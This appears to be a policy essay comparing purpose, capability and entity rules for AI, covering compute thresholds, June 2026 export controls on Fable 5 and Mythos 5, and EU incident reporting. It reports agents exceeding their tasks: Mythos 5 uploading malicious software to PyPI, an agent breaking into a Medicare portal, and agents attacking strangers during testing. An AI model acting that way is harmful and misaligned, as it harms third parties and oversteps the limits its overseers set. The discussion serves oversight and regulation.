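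Verified-access programmes may need similar controls, because they give trusted users models with weaker safeguards. AISI warns that capable agents may cause harm when people use them for internal research or with privileged access. Vetted testers are less likely to attack a stranger on purpose, but vetting them doesn't make the agent less likely to cause harm they didn't intend.

Anthropic later studied several cybersecurity incidents and reported that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and sometimes took harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. In one case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. A rule that measured only the model's hacking ability would have missed its willingness to do this.

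Testing might reveal that willingness before release. AISI found some of it while testing for something else, although its test also exposed strangers to the agents. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools don't exist yet. It calls instead for continuous checks while people use the system, closer to how society supervises drivers and doctors. This is a good argument against relying on a single certificate, but tests before release would still catch faults that show up in ordinary tasks.

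### What a compute threshold measures

Capability rules also need a trigger, and most proposals use the computing power spent on training. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, they do so because developers can measure it, know roughly how much they will use before they start, and need expensive hardware to use a lot of it. She calls such a threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk".

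SB 1047's threshold would not have counted the operations a model uses to answer a question, which can make a large difference to what the model can do. This omission became important in September 2024, the month of the bill's veto, when OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time working on them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

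Counting the training operations isn't simple either. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, and the legal threshold is 10^26. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that the later stages took between 10 and 20 per cent of the total. At those two shares, the totals would be:

- 8.5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 9.4 × 10^25
- 8.5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.06 × 10^26

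The first total is below the threshold and the second is above it. If a computer failure forced the developer to repeat a tenth of pretraining, and the law counted the repeated work, the first total would rise to about 1.03 × 10^26, even though the finished model could be identical to one trained without a failure. A regulator would also have to decide how to count the operations another model uses to produce training data, and those a released model uses to keep learning from its users.

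A threshold can also become too strict and too lenient at the same time. As computing power gets cheaper, ordinary models increasingly cross it, while better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If those methods halved the requirement every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 5 × 10^25 in two years, half of SB 1047's threshold. A developer could also run dozens of small models together, each below the threshold.

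A law could refer directly to a dangerous ability, such as writing working exploits. That would fit the rule's purpose much better, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it could discourage developers from testing for the ability, because a positive result would bring new duties. The government would probably have to require the tests or run them itself. Testers might still disagree about whether a model close to the threshold produces exploits reliably enough for the law to apply.

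### The export controls of June 2026

The US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to something Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers, not because of the models' training compute. The controls were a licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. HSF Kramer says this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

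Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A partial ban becomes a complete one when the company enforcing it can't check who meets its conditions. The same could happen under a purpose rule if a government gave a company until the end of the afternoon to limit access to authorised testers. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about citizenship and nationality.

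Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the administration feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse powerful AI. Restricting access by nationality was therefore a rough substitute for restricting it by purpose. The restriction excluded a Canadian lawyer and would have admitted an American working for a foreign intelligence service.

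The order may also have done little to keep the ability away from attackers. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. An order to Anthropic doesn't affect Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. But even if it was right about these flaws, the government could reasonably have worried that someone would use the same trick to reach the model's more dangerous abilities.

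Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the incident.

On 26 June, the government let defenders of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 companies and institutions got access, including many of the largest US companies, Fatimah reports. The government used their purpose to restore access without opening it to everyone, but outsiders couldn't see how it had chosen the organisations. A hospital with the same purpose wouldn't have known what evidence to send or where to appeal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

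### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly so it can examine the models' hacking abilities. The order says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls made the scheme voluntary only in name. OpenAI limited its June preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that distrusts the administration, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would need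 a very good reason to refuse such a request.

The government reportedly finished the details in August and didn't publish them. The Center imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. The published terms of the scheme wouldn't prevent this, though it may be unlikely. De Mooy accepts that the government may need to keep its tests secret, and points out that export-control rules have long had public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified testing methods. She would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government named a legal power to stop it.

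Publishing the criteria would make the scheme fairer but wouldn't make it cover much more. The scheme examines models before release, so it wouldn't reach an agent still in training, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. De Mooy also warns that tests of single models can miss risks that arise when many agents share tools, data and permissions.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that use-based and model-based rules both regulate the wrong thing. They compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank manages its money badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI service is like a bank's products because its safety depends on how the developer monitors it, protects its files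 and responds to new attacks.

An entity rule also doesn't need a definition of a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, so a law that required a report for each new one would need to specify how large an adjustment makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any important new ability or dangerous behaviour it had found in its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose a particular set of duties. Their examples range from public reports, through a chief risk officer or independent auditors, to supervision like that of a nuclear power plant.

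This approach would have suited the Medicare breach fairly well. A law could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents during training and report a break-in within, say, three days of finding it. The law might not have prevented the breach, but the Australian government would have learned of it about four weeks earlier. A further duty to search the logs promptly would have shortened the delay further.

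A law covering companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research suits the British case less well. AISI is a government institute, not a developer, so the law wouldn't have controlled its network. It could have made Anthropic and OpenAI set conditions before turning off their filters, but only if a regulator had foreseen that a trusted tester might need such conditions.

Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, as they already do with banks and employers, and that the trick would be easy to spot because so few companies would be involved. Legislators would find it harder to decide where to set the limit, because a higher one would spare more start-ups but cover fewer models.

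An entity rule also doesn't settle who should be allowed to write an exploit. The regulator could require a large developer to have a policy on this, but someone would still have to decide whether the hospital qualified.

### How the EU combines the approaches

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It bans the practices in Article 5, puts controls on high-risk applications, and gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models above the 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold. Someone who uses a model for a banned purpose can therefore break the law even if the developer has met its own duties, which apply whether or not anyone misuses the model.

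One of those duties, under Article 55(1)(c), is to report serious incidents. Such a rule could deal with an attack that nobody asked an agent to make, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the duty uncertain. OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident, in May 2026, involving RubyGems, which hosts software for the Ruby programming language. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI suggests that the unclear wording may be part of the reason. The Act could remove some of that doubt by stating whether a developer must report what an agent does during internal training.

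The table compares how the three kinds of rule would deal with each danger if the authorities enforced them reasonably well.

| Danger | Purpose rule | Capability rule | Entity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks a hosted model for an exploit | Refuses access unless vetting fails | Can block the ability, but for honest users too | Can require the developer to vet users |
| An approved user misuses access | May catch it through audits | Helps only if the ability is blocked for everyone | Can require monitoring |
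| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Can punish the user afterwards | Can stop publication, if the law covers the developer | Can set conditions on publication, for large developers only |
| A thief steals a model or a training method | Has no hold over the thief's use | Can require protection for the model, but may miss the method | Can require protection for both |
| A developer misuses its own model | Has no independent gatekeeper | Misses it if the rule applies only at release | Can require outside checks on internal use |
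| An agent attacks strangers during a permitted task | Approves the task and misses the attack | May reveal the risk through testing | Can require monitoring and prompt reports from the developer |
| A small company builds a dangerous model | Works if the company hosts the model and vets users | Works if the trigger measures the danger correctly | Misses a company below the spending limit |
| Several weaker models are dangerous together | Checks the user's purpose, not the combination | Misses them if it tests each model separately | Can cover the whole system if one large developer runs it |
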